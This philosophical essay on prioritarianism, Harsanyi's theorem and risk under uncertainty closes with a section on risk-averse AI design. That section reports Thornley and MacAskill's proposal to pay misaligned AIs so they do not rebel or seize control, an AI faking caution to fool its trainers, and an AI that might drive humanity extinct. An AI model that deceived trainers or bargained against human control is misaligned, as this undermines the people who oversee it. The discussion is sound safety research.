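*Antiprioritarianism* (Greaves 2015) makes the other part of the case against Technical prioritarianism, arguing that the intuition behind prioritarianism does not support it. Olga's numbers help show why. When her utility rises from 0 to 1, her welfare rises by 1, but when it rises from 9 to 10, her welfare rises by 19, from 81 to 100. The intuition is that of two equal benefits, the one to the worse-off person matters more. This leaves open whether 1 unit of welfare for someone at the bottom matters more than 19 for someone near the top, but a Technical prioritarian holds that the 1 unit matters more. McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, similarly doubts that anyone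 has reliable intuitions about how to distribute units derived from a set of axioms and a demanding mathematical construction.

Primitivist prioritarianism avoids these objections, but it is then hard to distinguish from utilitarianism. Because it uses the same f twice, its moral value is the sum of everyone's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Someone who thinks that this utility *is* welfare will call the view utilitarianism, and Greaves agrees that the difference is only terminological. I would add, as her argument allows, that the view still disagrees in substance with a utilitarian who accepts the primitive scale and adds up w, because that utilitarian rejects the policy in the table.

 

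### Broome's doubts about a separate scale

Broome does not think that a primitive scale comes for free. If one quantity of welfare is greater than another, something has to make it so, and he suggests an answer:

1. One difference in welfare is greater than another if it counts for more when we weigh the two against each other.
2. Suppose that x is better for a person than y, and y is better for her than z, but that y for certain is better for her than even odds of x and z.
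3. The possible fall from y to z then counts for more than the possible rise from y to x.
4. By step 1, the fall is the greater difference in welfare.
5. It is also the greater difference in utility, because y has a higher utility than the average of x and z. The same reasoning applies to other gambles, so utility measures welfare.

Broome himself calls this argument weak, since the gamble might be worse only because risk to welfare is bad. Suppose x, y and z are 81, 36 and 1 on a primitive scale of welfare, and her utility is the square root of her welfare. The fall from y to z is then smaller than the rise from y to x in welfare (35 against 45) but larger in utility (5 against 3). Someone who believes in the primitive scale will say that she is averse to risk, and step 4 assumes that this is wrong.

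Broome thinks a theorem of Harsanyi's strengthens the argument. It shows that, under plausible assumptions, the same utilities also determine how one person's gain weighs against another's loss. If utilities settle both kinds of weighing, it is harder to see what purpose a separate scale of welfare would serve.

Step 1 is a problem for prioritarians even without the theorem. If a benefit is greater because it counts for more, two equal benefits cannot count for different amounts, and the central claim of prioritarianism contradicts itself. Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, therefore questions whether the view is intelligible, but he leaves the matter open. Prioritarians can reject his account of quantities of welfare, but they then need another one.

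### Otsuka's argument from rational preference

Otsuka reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, through what it is rational for a person to want for her own sake:

1. The measure of a person's welfare comes from the self-interested preferences she would have if she were fully informed and thinking clearly.
2. Such preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
3. Of two gambles, it is therefore rational for her to prefer the one with the higher expected welfare.
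4. If a choice affects only her, others may choose what it is rational for her to prefer.
5. Prioritarians sometimes forbid this, so prioritarianism is false.

In Otsuka's main example, a manager has to post an employee to the city or the suburbs. The manager is the aunt of the employee's teenage son, who has a 50% chance of developing a severe disability. The city would be better for him if he develops it, and the suburbs would be better for him, by a slightly larger margin, if he does not. His aunt cannot ask him what he wants. The suburbs offer him higher expected welfare, but prioritarian weights can favour the city. Parfit conceded that it would be implausible to treat people in ways they could not rationally choose, and Otsuka argues that choosing the city would treat the nephew in such a way.

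Otsuka also accuses prioritarians of double counting. Parfit thought it more urgent to relieve someone's pain if her life is otherwise going badly than if she is enjoying the view from a summit she has just climbed. Otsuka replies that the person herself could rationally care more about the pain in the first case. Her utilities would then already include the difference, because they reflect her preferences, and a prioritarian who adds a further weight would count it again.

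Giving up the independence axiom would not help the prioritarian, because rank-dependent utility also derives its scale from preferences among gambles. Otsuka accepts that the worse off can have a stronger claim. When there are two children instead of one, he thinks there is reason to favour the sick child, because the children's interests compete.

### Measuring welfare without gambles

Otsuka's argument depends mainly on Premise 1, and a prioritarian can accept the axioms but deny that the resulting utility measures welfare. Otsuka answers that Parfit, at least, cannot say this, because he defined the best life for someone as the one she has the strongest self-interested reasons to want. But that definition only ranks lives, and a prioritarian also needs to know whether the gap between the best life and the second-best is larger than the gap between the second-best and the third.

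One way to measure welfare without mentioning risk is to ask people to compare the strengths of their preferences. Someone may judge that her preference for $1 over nothing is stronger than her preference for $11 over $10. Enough consistent judgements of this kind produce a scale, which McCarthy calls the natural measure. He cites experiments in which this measure differed from von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. That helps the prioritarian by showing that the two scales are distinct, but it also creates a problem, since the same ranking of outcomes can be utilitarian on one scale and prioritarian on the other. People who find it obvious that a unit of welfare should go to the worse off seldom say which unit they mean, so McCarthy doubts that their intuitions are reliable.

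Health economists have another method, the time trade-off, which doesn't involve gambles. If someone regards ten years with a disability as exactly as good as eight years in full health, a year with the disability is worth 0.8 of a healthy one. Otsuka objects that the calculation treats every extra year as equally valuable, which is doubtful, and that the standard way to correct it is to ask people about gambles. This is a fair criticism of present practice, but direct comparisons of differences could in principle make the correction without gambles.

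Prioritarians can also keep von Neumann–Morgenstern utility as their measure and accept the verdict about Olga. Rabinowicz (2001), in *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty*, replies to Broome this way, denying that a prospect that is better for everyone must be better overall. The concave function then does change choices, including Olga's.

So the concavity of g is a substantive claim if two people can agree on the size of each gain and loss, using a method that does not depend on their moral views, and still disagree about what to do. For the policy in the table, they would have to agree that one person loses 19 and the other gains 12. If one of them thinks the loss is 1 and the gain is 2, they disagree about how well people's lives are going, and neither needs to give anyone priority.

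A government's choices alone don't show whether it is prioritarian or utilitarian. One that ranks policies by the sum of the square roots of people's incomes may be prioritarian, or it may equally be utilitarian and believe that an extra $1,000 does less for the rich than for the poor. To tell which, we need to know how much it thinks the money adds to each person's welfare.

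## Priority to the worse off when outcomes are uncertain

Suppose someone can have a welfare of 49 for certain or an even chance of 0 or 100. The gamble gives her more welfare on average, 50. But a prioritarian planner who averages the square roots of welfare scores the gamble at 5 (half of 0 plus half of 10) and the sure 49 at 7. The planner therefore refuses the gamble on her behalf, even if she wants to take it and the choice affects nobody else.

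### People and possible outcomes

The planner would use the same arithmetic to divide welfare between two people. If both have 49, the square roots average 7. If one has 0 and the other has 100, they average 5. These are the same values as in the gamble, but each half is now a share of the population instead of a probability. The concave function favours an even spread, whether across possible outcomes or across people.

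The planner would also give up the same share of welfare to remove the risk as to remove the inequality. They value the gamble no more than a sure 25, so they would give up half of the person's expected welfare to avoid it, and they would give up half of the total to make the two people equal, at 25 each. A planner who weights harm more than benefit, with a fixed baseline of 49, also refuses the gamble if λ is above 51/49, or about 1.04.

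Harsanyi based an argument on this resemblance. He imagined an observer with an equal chance of being each person in society, for whom a society with welfare levels of 0 and 100 is the gamble. He thought the observer should maximise expected utility, and concluded that this supports utilitarianism. Buchak, in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, starts from the same idea but uses a different theory of risk, and concludes that people who are worse off than others should get extra weight. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, rejects the method. He argues that if we impose a great burden on someone to give small benefits to many people who are better off, the fact that she would have accepted the risk when she didn't know who she was is a poor justification.

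Despite the resemblance, the two cases also differ in whose attitude to risk the function describes. Someone whose own utility is the square root of her welfare refuses the gamble because it is worse for her. But if one lottery is better for a person than another exactly when it gives her more welfare on average, then the gamble is better for her, and the planner needs some other justification for refusing it.

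### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi proved that a planner can refuse such gambles only by giving up a principle that most people find attractive. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his theorem for a fixed population with three premises:

1. The planner's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
2. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for her satisfies the axioms too.
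3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The third premise is known as ex ante Pareto. "Ex ante" means that it compares people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. From these premises it follows that the planner ranks lotteries by the expected value of

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

where each u is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for one person, on a suitable scale. A short argument shows why the planner can't use a curved function of these utilities:

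1. If two lotteries give everyone the same expected utility, the planner is indifferent between them, by premise 3. The planner's value for a lottery therefore depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. Call this function W.
2. Toss a coin between two outcomes, x and y. Each person's expected utility is halfway between her utilities for x and y, so the planner's value for the toss is W at that midpoint.
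3. By premise 1, the planner also values the toss at the average of W at x and W at y.
4. So W at the midpoint equals the average of W at the two ends, and the same holds for any other odds. This makes W linear: a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ, plus a constant.
5. Each a is positive, by premise 3, so we can choose units of utility that make every a equal to 1.

The square root function fails at step 4. For the person facing the gamble, the square root of the midpoint, 50, is about 7.07, but the average of the square roots of 0 and 100 is only 5.

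As Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, puts it, a planner who wants to favour equality has to choose between rationality and Pareto. Prioritarians have gone both ways. Where E stands for the average over possible outcomes, the two main versions rank lotteries by

ex post: E[g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ)]

ex ante: g(E[w₁]) + … + g(E[wₙ])

An ex post prioritarian applies the concave function to each person's welfare in each possible outcome and then averages across outcomes. An ex ante prioritarian applies it to each person's expected welfare.

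### Ex post prioritarians give up Pareto

The planner who refuses the gamble is an ex post prioritarian. They satisfy premise 1 because they maximise the expectation of a single function of outcomes. But they choose the worse prospect for the only person involved.

With more people, they can also choose something that is worse for everyone in prospect and less equal. Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, discusses a case by the philosopher Toby Ord:

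| Option | Welfare if heads | Welfare if tails | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared risk | 4 and 4 | 100 and 100 | 52 and 52 |
| No risk | 36 and 49 | 36 and 49 | 36 and 49 |

With the square root, the shared risk scores ½ × 4 + ½ × 20 = 12, and the option without risk scores 6 + 7 = 13. The planner therefore chooses the option without risk, although the shared risk would keep the two people equal however the coin landed and give both more on average.

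The prioritarians Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug replied that people who place no value on equality as such have no special reason to worry about the inequality here. This reply is consistent, but Ord points out that many prioritarians adopted the view to justify their preference for more equal distributions, and the case is a serious problem for them.

Fleurbaey objects to the planner's caution even without the second option. If everyone faces the same risk and will end up equally well off, a dislike of inequality cannot explain why the planner is more cautious than the people themselves. He considers this paternalism hard to justify.

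### Ex ante prioritarians give up expected utility

An ex ante prioritarian takes the gamble for the single person, since √50 is greater than √49. This view causes a problem when two people's welfare depends on the same coin toss. Suppose a planner who holds it can give Ann and Bob 49 each, or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 100 and which gets 0. The toss gives each an expected welfare of 50, so the planner scores it at 2 × √50, or about 14.14, and chooses it over the equal division, which scores 14. But whichever way the coin lands, the result scores 10, and the planner would rather have had the equal division.

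Fleurbaey imagines an adviser who shares the planner's values and knows how the coin will land. The adviser would recommend the equal division in either case, so the planner knows the advice without hearing it. Fleurbaey gives the example of a change in climate that will either help the extreme latitudes and hurt the tropics or do the opposite. If everyone's expected welfare stays the same, an ex ante planner counts the change as harmless, despite knowing that it is certain to make the distribution of welfare much worse.

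The planner's preference for the toss violates the independence axiom, because the planner considers giving Ann 100 and Bob 0 exactly as good as the reverse, yet prefers tossing a coin between the two to either. Some people see this violation as an advantage. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that tossing a coin for a prize is fairer than giving it to Ann, although one person wins and the other loses in either case. Fleurbaey answers that if having had a fair chance is good for Bob, his welfare should be higher after losing a fair toss than after getting no chance. We can then keep the axioms by describing outcomes more fully, as Koch and colleagues do for counterfactual harm.

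An ex ante planner who recalculates after each event can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose the planner has chosen the toss and Ann has lost. The result scores 10, so if someone now offers 48 each, which scores about 13.86, the planner accepts. Ann and Bob then get 48 each, when they could have had 49 each at the start. The planner can avoid this by foreseeing the offer, or by continuing to count the chances people had before the toss. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, who defended the ex ante approach in 1992, proposed letting decisions depend on the past like this. A planner who does so must keep an outcome they would reject if they considered only people's present situation.

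### A third version

Another version avoids the result in Ord's case and keeps expected utility. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the level of welfare that would be equally good if everyone had it, and averages these levels over the possible outcomes. With the square root, this level is the square of the average square root of welfare. In Ord's case, the shared risk gives a level of either 4 or 100, which averages 52, and the option without risk gives 42.25, so the planner takes the shared risk.

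This planner ranks outcomes that are certain as other prioritarians do, and respects people's prospects whenever everyone ends up equally well off. But the planner violates ex ante Pareto when a risk creates inequality. For example, the planner values Ann and Bob's coin toss at 25 and the equal division at 49.

But their choices can depend on people the decision does not affect. Suppose Ann can have a welfare level of 49 for certain or an even chance of 0 or 100, and Bob's welfare is the same whatever she gets. If Bob has 0, the gamble is worth 12.5 and the sure amount 12.25, so the planner chooses the gamble. If Bob has 100, the gamble is worth 62.5 and the sure amount 72.25, so the planner refuses it. The choice could depend on Bob's welfare in this way even if he died centuries ago. Fleurbaey, who favours criteria of this kind, acknowledges that it would be awkward for governments to have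 to consider the welfare of past generations.

Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, show that a condition against this kind of dependence leads back to ex post prioritarianism. Theirs is the first set of axioms that singles out the ex post view. For three or more people, a planner's ranking is ex post prioritarian if and only if it satisfies these conditions:

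- The planner maximises the expected value of some function of outcomes.
- Among outcomes without risk, one that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall.
- Among outcomes without risk, the ranking satisfies Pigou–Dalton.
- The ranking is continuous.
- People who face the same risk under both options make no difference to which option is better.

The second condition is weaker than Harsanyi's Pareto premise because it does not cover prospects. A prioritarian who accepts the other conditions therefore has to reject ex ante Pareto.

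Adler and colleagues also study planners who give absolute priority to people below a threshold of "enough". Such a planner refuses any gamble that might drop someone from just above the threshold to just below it, no matter how small the chance or how large the prize. This is like giving harm infinite weight, with the threshold as the baseline, and it violates continuity and expected utility.

### One child or two

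In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) argued that prioritarians are wrong to treat a risk to one person like a conflict between two people. Their later chapter, *Equality versus Priority*, develops the argument with a version of Nagel's city-and-suburb example. A child's welfare will be 39 in the city and 30 in the suburb if she turns out to be disabled, and 60 in the city and 70 in the suburb if she stays healthy.

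Suppose a parent has one child, Cathy, who has a 50% chance of developing the disability. Her expected welfare is 50 in the suburb and 49.5 in the city. Now suppose a parent has two children, Ann, who is healthy, and Ben, who is certain to develop the disability. An ex post prioritarian who uses the square root chooses the city for both families. For Ann and Ben, the city gives √60 + √39, or about 13.99, and the suburb gives √70 + √30, or about 13.84. For Cathy, both sums are halved because each outcome has a 50% chance, so the city still ranks higher.

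Otsuka and Voorhoeve object to this on two grounds. If the parent chooses the suburb and Cathy becomes disabled, the parent can tell her that it was the best choice for her, given what anyone knew. Nobody could say that to Ben, because the suburb was never going to be good for him. Ben can also complain, as Cathy cannot, that the parent passed him over to benefit someone already better off.

The second objection does not depend on the parent maximising Cathy's expected welfare. Suppose Denise and Edmund would each have 60 in the city, while the suburb brings a 50% chance of a gain of 10 + d and a 50% chance of a loss of 10. In one version, both the possible gain and the possible loss are Denise's. In the other, the gain would go to Denise and the loss to Edmund. An ex post prioritarian who takes the square root of each child's welfare accepts the suburb in both versions if d is at least about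 0.91. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think d should have to be larger when Edmund is exposed to a loss for Denise's sake, even if the parent is cautious about Denise's own risks. They cite surveys in which people gave more weight to the worst off when different people's interests conflicted, although others have questioned this reading.

An ex ante prioritarian does distinguish the two versions. Any d above zero is enough when Denise is the only person involved, whereas d must be at least about 0.43 if Edmund bears the risk. But the ex ante view has a problem when two children have equal prospects. The table lists the choices in four cases using the square root, along with the choices Otsuka and Voorhoeve consider right.

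| Case | Ex post | Ex ante | Third version | Otsuka and Voorhoeve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One child at risk | City | Suburb | Suburb | Suburb |
| Two children, one known to be the disabled one | City | City | City | City |
| Two children, exactly one will be disabled, equally likely to be either | City | Suburb | City | City |
| Two children, both or neither will be disabled | City | Suburb | Suburb | Suburb |

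In the third case, the suburb gives each child a better prospect, but it will certainly leave one at 30 and the other at 70. In the fourth, the children do well or badly together, so neither can gain at the other's expense. The two cases have identical ex post scores because the planner adds up each child's possible outcomes regardless of which ones occur together.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that inequality matters in itself. The third version matches their choices in the table, but it gives the same result whether a risk falls on Denise alone or is divided between her and Edmund, because the final pattern of welfare is the same. They therefore add a concern for equality in people's prospects. Parfit tried to stay prioritarian by giving extra weight both to people whose expected welfare is low and to people who end up badly off. His view explains why Edmund's position matters, but it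 gives the planner equally strong reason to choose the city whether or not the children share a fate.

### Caution, complaints and autonomy

Parfit defends the ex post choice for a single person. Suppose Tom, who is unconscious, is equally likely to be at a welfare level of 10 or 80. One treatment would raise him to 20 if he is badly off, and the other would raise him to 91 if he is well off. Parfit would give the first, although its expected benefit is 5 and the second's is 5.5. He argues that when we do not know what someone wants, it can be wrong to take risks for him that he could rationally take himself. But Otsuka's wilderness case suggests that some of our caution in choosing for others may come from a wish not to harm them.

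Parfit also denies that the planner's choice is worse for everyone in the sense that matters. An option can give each of two people worse prospects even though we know it will turn out better for one of them, who may be the one who needs it more. This reply is good when exactly one of two children will be disabled, but less persuasive in Ord's case, where the two people's welfare rises and falls together.

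Suppose we add a second patient, Ted, who will be well off if Tom is badly off and badly off if Tom is well off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree that we should then help whoever is badly off. Parfit replies that nothing has changed from Tom's point of view, so if Tom can complain when we leave him at 10 in the case with Ted, he should have the same complaint when he is alone. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would answer that with Ted, we passed over Tom to benefit someone better off. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a person's complaint can depend on who received the benefit instead.

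Parfit separates priority from equality by comparing two worlds. In one, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In the other, a billion people each suffer one minute of agony. The second contains more agony in total, about 1,900 years against 1,500, but Parfit thinks the first is clearly worse. Neither world contains any inequality, so inequality cannot explain this judgment, but prioritarians can say that suffering matters more when it makes someone's whole life worse. A utilitarian might respond that a century of agony is more than 52 million times as bad for a person as one minute of it. If so, the comparison bears on how to measure welfare and does not support priority.

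If Tom were awake and wanted the riskier treatment, Parfit would give it to him out of respect for his autonomy. Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, develop this into a general reply. A prioritarian can also value people's authority over their own lives. When only one person is at risk, respecting her autonomy means giving weight to the choice she would make for herself, but when two people's interests conflict, deferring to one means overruling the other. This would explain why the two kinds of case differ, even if autonomy does not always decide the matter.

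Otsuka and Voorhoeve try to exclude this reply by supposing that the decision-maker is a stranger and the child is too young to have informed preferences. Agmon and Hitchens think this creates a different problem, because if nobody knows what the child values, her welfare numbers have to come from a list of things that are good for anyone, whatever they want or enjoy. The argument would then count only against prioritarians who accept such a list. Their reply limits the argument's scope but does not defeat it, since planners often have to decide for people they cannot consult.

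Porter (*In Defence of the Priority View*, 2012) grants that prioritarians may ignore the unity of a single life. He does not think this clearly counts against a view about distributing welfare between people, and he does not find the intuition behind the objection decisive. This defence suits someone who offers prioritarianism only as an account of fair distribution, but it helps less if a planner applies the same formula to every choice, including the gamble with 0 or 100.

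### Is ex post prioritarianism a rival to utilitarianism?

McCarthy (2008) raises a deeper objection in *Utilitarianism and Prioritarianism II*, claiming that the ex post view was "probably never a genuine alternative" to utilitarianism. He considers ex ante prioritarianism defensible, but for reasons very different from those that usually attract people to the priority view.

The worry that g only relabels welfare arises again here, because an ex post prioritarian ranks every lottery just as a utilitarian who measures welfare by g(w) does. They disagree about what is better for the person facing the gamble. The prioritarian says that the sure 49 is worse for her than the gamble but better overall, while this utilitarian says that it is better for her too.

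McCarthy finds the prioritarian's claim implausible because it implies that, in a world with only one person, it can be better if she does what is worse for her. A prioritarian who can measure welfare without using gambles can still give the claim a definite meaning. The 2025 theorem by Adler and colleagues does not provide such a measure, because it takes the welfare numbers as given.

The economist Amartya Sen raised the corresponding doubt about Harsanyi. The theorem yields a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but utilitarians want to maximise a sum of welfare. If everyone's utility is the square root of her welfare, as Primitivist prioritarianism allows, all three premises can hold and the planner still prefers welfare of 49 for each of two people to 0 for one and 100 for the other. A utilitarian who adds up welfare would prefer the second outcome, because its total is 100 rather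 than 98. Unlike the ex post planner at the start, this planner does not overrule anyone, because each person would also refuse the gamble for herself.

John Weymark formalised Sen's criticism. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he summarises the criticism as the claim that expected utility theory only ranks lotteries, whereas utilitarianism needs a scale on which differences in welfare have definite sizes. Fleurbaey and Mongin's *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2016) recounts that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept the criticism without examining it further, and those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it.

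Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether the earlier utilitarians had a definite scale in mind, and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up people's good but did not explain how to tell whether one gain was twice as large as another. If "well-being" could have referred to any of several scales, Harsanyi did not confuse utility with a quantity the word already named. He proposed a way to make the word precise and then asked whether utilitarianism, in that sense, was true.

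Her defence concerns what utilitarians meant before decision theory existed. Someone today can still choose another scale, such as the natural measure. If people are averse to risk on that scale, a planner who follows Harsanyi will give priority to the worse off. How much priority depends on how much risk people would accept for themselves.

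## Risk-averse and loss-averse designs for AI systems

A planner has to take people's attitudes to risk as given, but the designer of an artificial agent can try to choose the agent's attitude. Some designs use a smooth concave utility function, and others use one with a kink where losses begin, as in loss aversion. The agent's goals also depend on the function's input, which may be the agent's own money or a score it earns in training.

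### An agent that accepts a small payment

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might try to take control from humans, who could offer it resources to cooperate instead. But if it values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe.

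Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs to be risk averse in the resources they control, such as money and computing power. Their main example is an agent with wealth of w dollars and the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

A sure $40 has a utility of 0.330, and an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.316, so the agent takes the $40. It would choose the gamble over a sure $37.

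The same function sets the price of cooperation:

1. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and leaves the agent with nothing if it fails. Utility never reaches 1, however large the prize, so rebelling is worth less than 0.5.
2. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. Cooperating is then worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)).
3. This is at least 0.5 if e^(−0.01x) is no more than 1/51.
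4. So x has to be at least 100 × ln 51, or about 393.18. An offer of $394 is enough.

Spread over time, that is about ten cents a day if the agent discounts future payments at 10% a year. The general formula is 100 × ln(p/(p − q)), where p is the chance of payment and q is the chance of a successful rebellion.

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Sufficient offer |
|---|---|---|
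| 90% | 50% | $82 |
| 60% | 50% | $180 |
| 51% | 50% | $394 |
| 99% | 98% | $460 |
| 50% | 50% | No finite offer guarantees cooperation |

### Why constant absolute risk aversion?

For this utility function, the Arrow–Pratt measure is 0.01 at every level of wealth. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. Giving the agent an extra k dollars changes its utilities to

u(w + k) = e^(−0.01k) × u(w) + 1 − e^(−0.01k)

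This is a positive affine transformation, so the agent makes the same choices among gambles whether it is rich or poor. An agent with logarithmic utility, however, takes the sure $40 when it has $10 but the gamble on $100 when it has $1,000.

Thornley and MacAskill favor constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) because it keeps an agent from taking bigger risks as it earns more. CARA also makes training simpler, because trainers can work out the right choice without knowing how much money the agent thinks it has. Because the CARA utility function has an upper limit, past some point a larger prize cannot make up for a lower chance of success, whereas with logarithmic utility a large enough prize always can.

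They also expect a sophisticated agent to have little reason to abandon CARA. CARA satisfies all four axioms, and a CARA agent that refuses a gamble once also refuses any number of independent repetitions of it, unlike the agent with a kink, which refused one bet but accepted two.

The agent is extremely cautious by human standards. It refuses any 50-50 bet that could lose it $70, however much it could win. Rabin considered such refusals absurd when a theory predicted that people would make them, but this agent is designed to make them.

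Losing x dollars lowers the agent's utility e^(0.01x) times as much as gaining x dollars raises it. That ratio is 1.01 for one dollar and about 2.7 for a hundred. It grows with x but doesn't depend on the agent's wealth, whereas a kink in the utility function has a fixed ratio at one reference point.

### Too little caution and too much

One objection is that a very powerful AI might be almost certain its rebellion would succeed. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payment would not restrain such an AI if it were less confident of being paid than of rebelling successfully. They reply that less powerful AIs will probably come first, and that humans could pay these to reveal their goals or help make later systems safe. This would require the AI to trust the offer, which is difficult when developers control most of what it sees, though a long record of small payments might help.

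More risk aversion is not always safer. Suppose the agent can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. The agent in the example, whose utility function has a risk-aversion constant of 0.01, cooperates, but it would steal if the constant were above about 0.07. Lower constants can also prevent a rebellion, but they require a larger offer. At 0.000001, the agent is almost neutral about gambles of $1,000, and the offer needed rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day.

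The agent decides not to steal without considering the victim. Its utility function measures only its own resources, so a stranger's loss doesn't count unless the agent has some other reason to care about it. If the theft would bring in more than about $70, the agent would steal. The harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues would count the victim's loss.

Applying the same curve to other people's welfare could be worse than leaving their welfare out of the AI's goals. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to. It would give up a near-certain chance of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI with this attitude to human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of something worse. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine CARA with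 the goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

### Would training produce the trait?

Developers can offer an AI small gambles during training, but they cannot safely offer it control of the world. An AI that already wanted vast resources and knew it was in training might also pretend to be cautious. Thornley and MacAskill concede that their plan would fail if the AI fooled its trainers. They hope that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it is capable of such deception, and they cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles.

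One of their methods pays the AI during ordinary reinforcement learning so that the utility of its total pay rises linearly with its reward. If each point of reward adds 0.1 to its utility, an agent that starts with nothing earns $69 in total for five points and $230 for nine. Maximising its average reward therefore also maximises its average utility. If only two rewards are possible, attitudes to risk make no difference, as with the two hospital programs, so the method teaches the AI nothing about risk.

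Because of this equivalence, an agent that cares only about reward and ignores the money would behave during this training exactly like one that is risk averse in money. Developers therefore could not tell the two agents apart by this behavior, though the two might act very differently when offered a chance to rebel.

### Transforming the parts or the total

Designers often want an agent to do well on several measures. They can apply a concave or kinked function to each score and then add, or they can add first and apply the function to the total. Here is an example with two possible answers from a chatbot, and a function that doubles anything below zero:

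| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Function applied to the total | Function applied to each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | −2 | 3 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Answer B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The agent favours A if it transforms the total, but B if it transforms each score. When the scores are certain, neither a function of the total nor a weight on net losses can change which answer the agent chooses.

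The order also matters in another way when there is risk. Suppose one method of answering has even odds of scoring +1 on both measures or −1 on both. Another scores +1 on one measure, chosen by a coin flip, and −1 on the other. Transforming each score before adding gives both methods an average total of −1. Transforming the total instead gives an average of −1 for the first method and 0 for the second, because only the first can fail on both measures.

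Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, transformed each objective separately. They wanted an agent that would attend most to its worst score without ignoring the others. One of their functions was 1 − e^(−x), which has the same shape as the CARA function. Another, which they called "split-function exp-log loss aversion", was

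f(x) = ln(1 + x), if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x), otherwise

In one task, an agent had to carry two bottles to a destination and could drop one on the way, losing 50 points. When dropped bottles broke, the agent with the split function learned faster than one using an earlier method with a fixed threshold.

Both halves of the split function have a slope of 1 at zero, so it has no kink there, despite its name. A loss of 0.1 counts as 0.105 and a gain of 0.1 as 0.095. The asymmetry is large only for large changes. A loss of 3 counts as about 19 and a gain of 3 as 1.4.

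The agent also applied the function to its estimate of the average future reward for each objective, not to each possible result. It would therefore value a sure score of −2 on an objective the same as an even chance of −4 or 0, so it is not averse to risk in any one objective. Ex ante prioritarianism has the same structure, with people in place of objectives.

### The Inada reward transformation

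A similar idea later appeared in the training of language models. Developers often train a chatbot with reward models, which are programs that score its answers, and add up the scores. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, objected that a high score for helpfulness can then hide a very low one for harmlessness. They transformed the harmlessness score s before adding it to the helpfulness score. With the settings they chose, the formula was

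ln(1 + s), if s is above 0

2s, otherwise

This transformation has a kink at zero, where its slope drops from 2 to 1, and the slope keeps falling as the score rises. The transformation is named after the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe utility from consumption. One of these conditions requires the slope of utility to approach infinity as consumption approaches zero, but the transformation's slope never exceeds 2.

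The kink needs a meaningful zero, and the reward models do not have one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained them on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, which, like the comparisons between clips of behaviour, determine scores only up to an added constant. Adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well but would move many answers across the threshold. The researchers chose the threshold by trying several values and keeping the one with the best results.

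Their experiment used Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, and a set of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. Another language model compared each trained model's answers with those of a baseline trained on the plain sum. The win rates below leave out ties.

| Change to the scores | Harmlessness: wins | Harmlessness: ties | Helpfulness: wins | Helpfulness: ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kink and curve | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
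| Curve only | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| Kink only | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |
| Add 10 to every harmlessness score | 66% | 70% | 51% | 30% |
| Add 3 to every helpfulness score | 75% | 61% | 52% | 26% |

With the kink and the curve, the new model gave the less harmful answer in about 34% of comparisons and the more harmful one in 11%; the rest were ties. Helpfulness hardly changed. With the curve alone, the model often avoided answering, which made it safe but much less useful.

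The last two rows, from the appendix, cast doubt on the main result. With a slope of 1 on both sides and no curve, the transformation only adds a constant to every score, so it should not change which behaviour is best. Yet adding 3 to the helpfulness score produced the same two win rates as the kink and curve together. A constant can affect training while the program is still learning what average reward to expect, and training also involves chance. Either way, the experiment does not establish that the shape of the function made the model safer. The reported standard errors, about one percentage point, are far too small to account for such differences between training runs.

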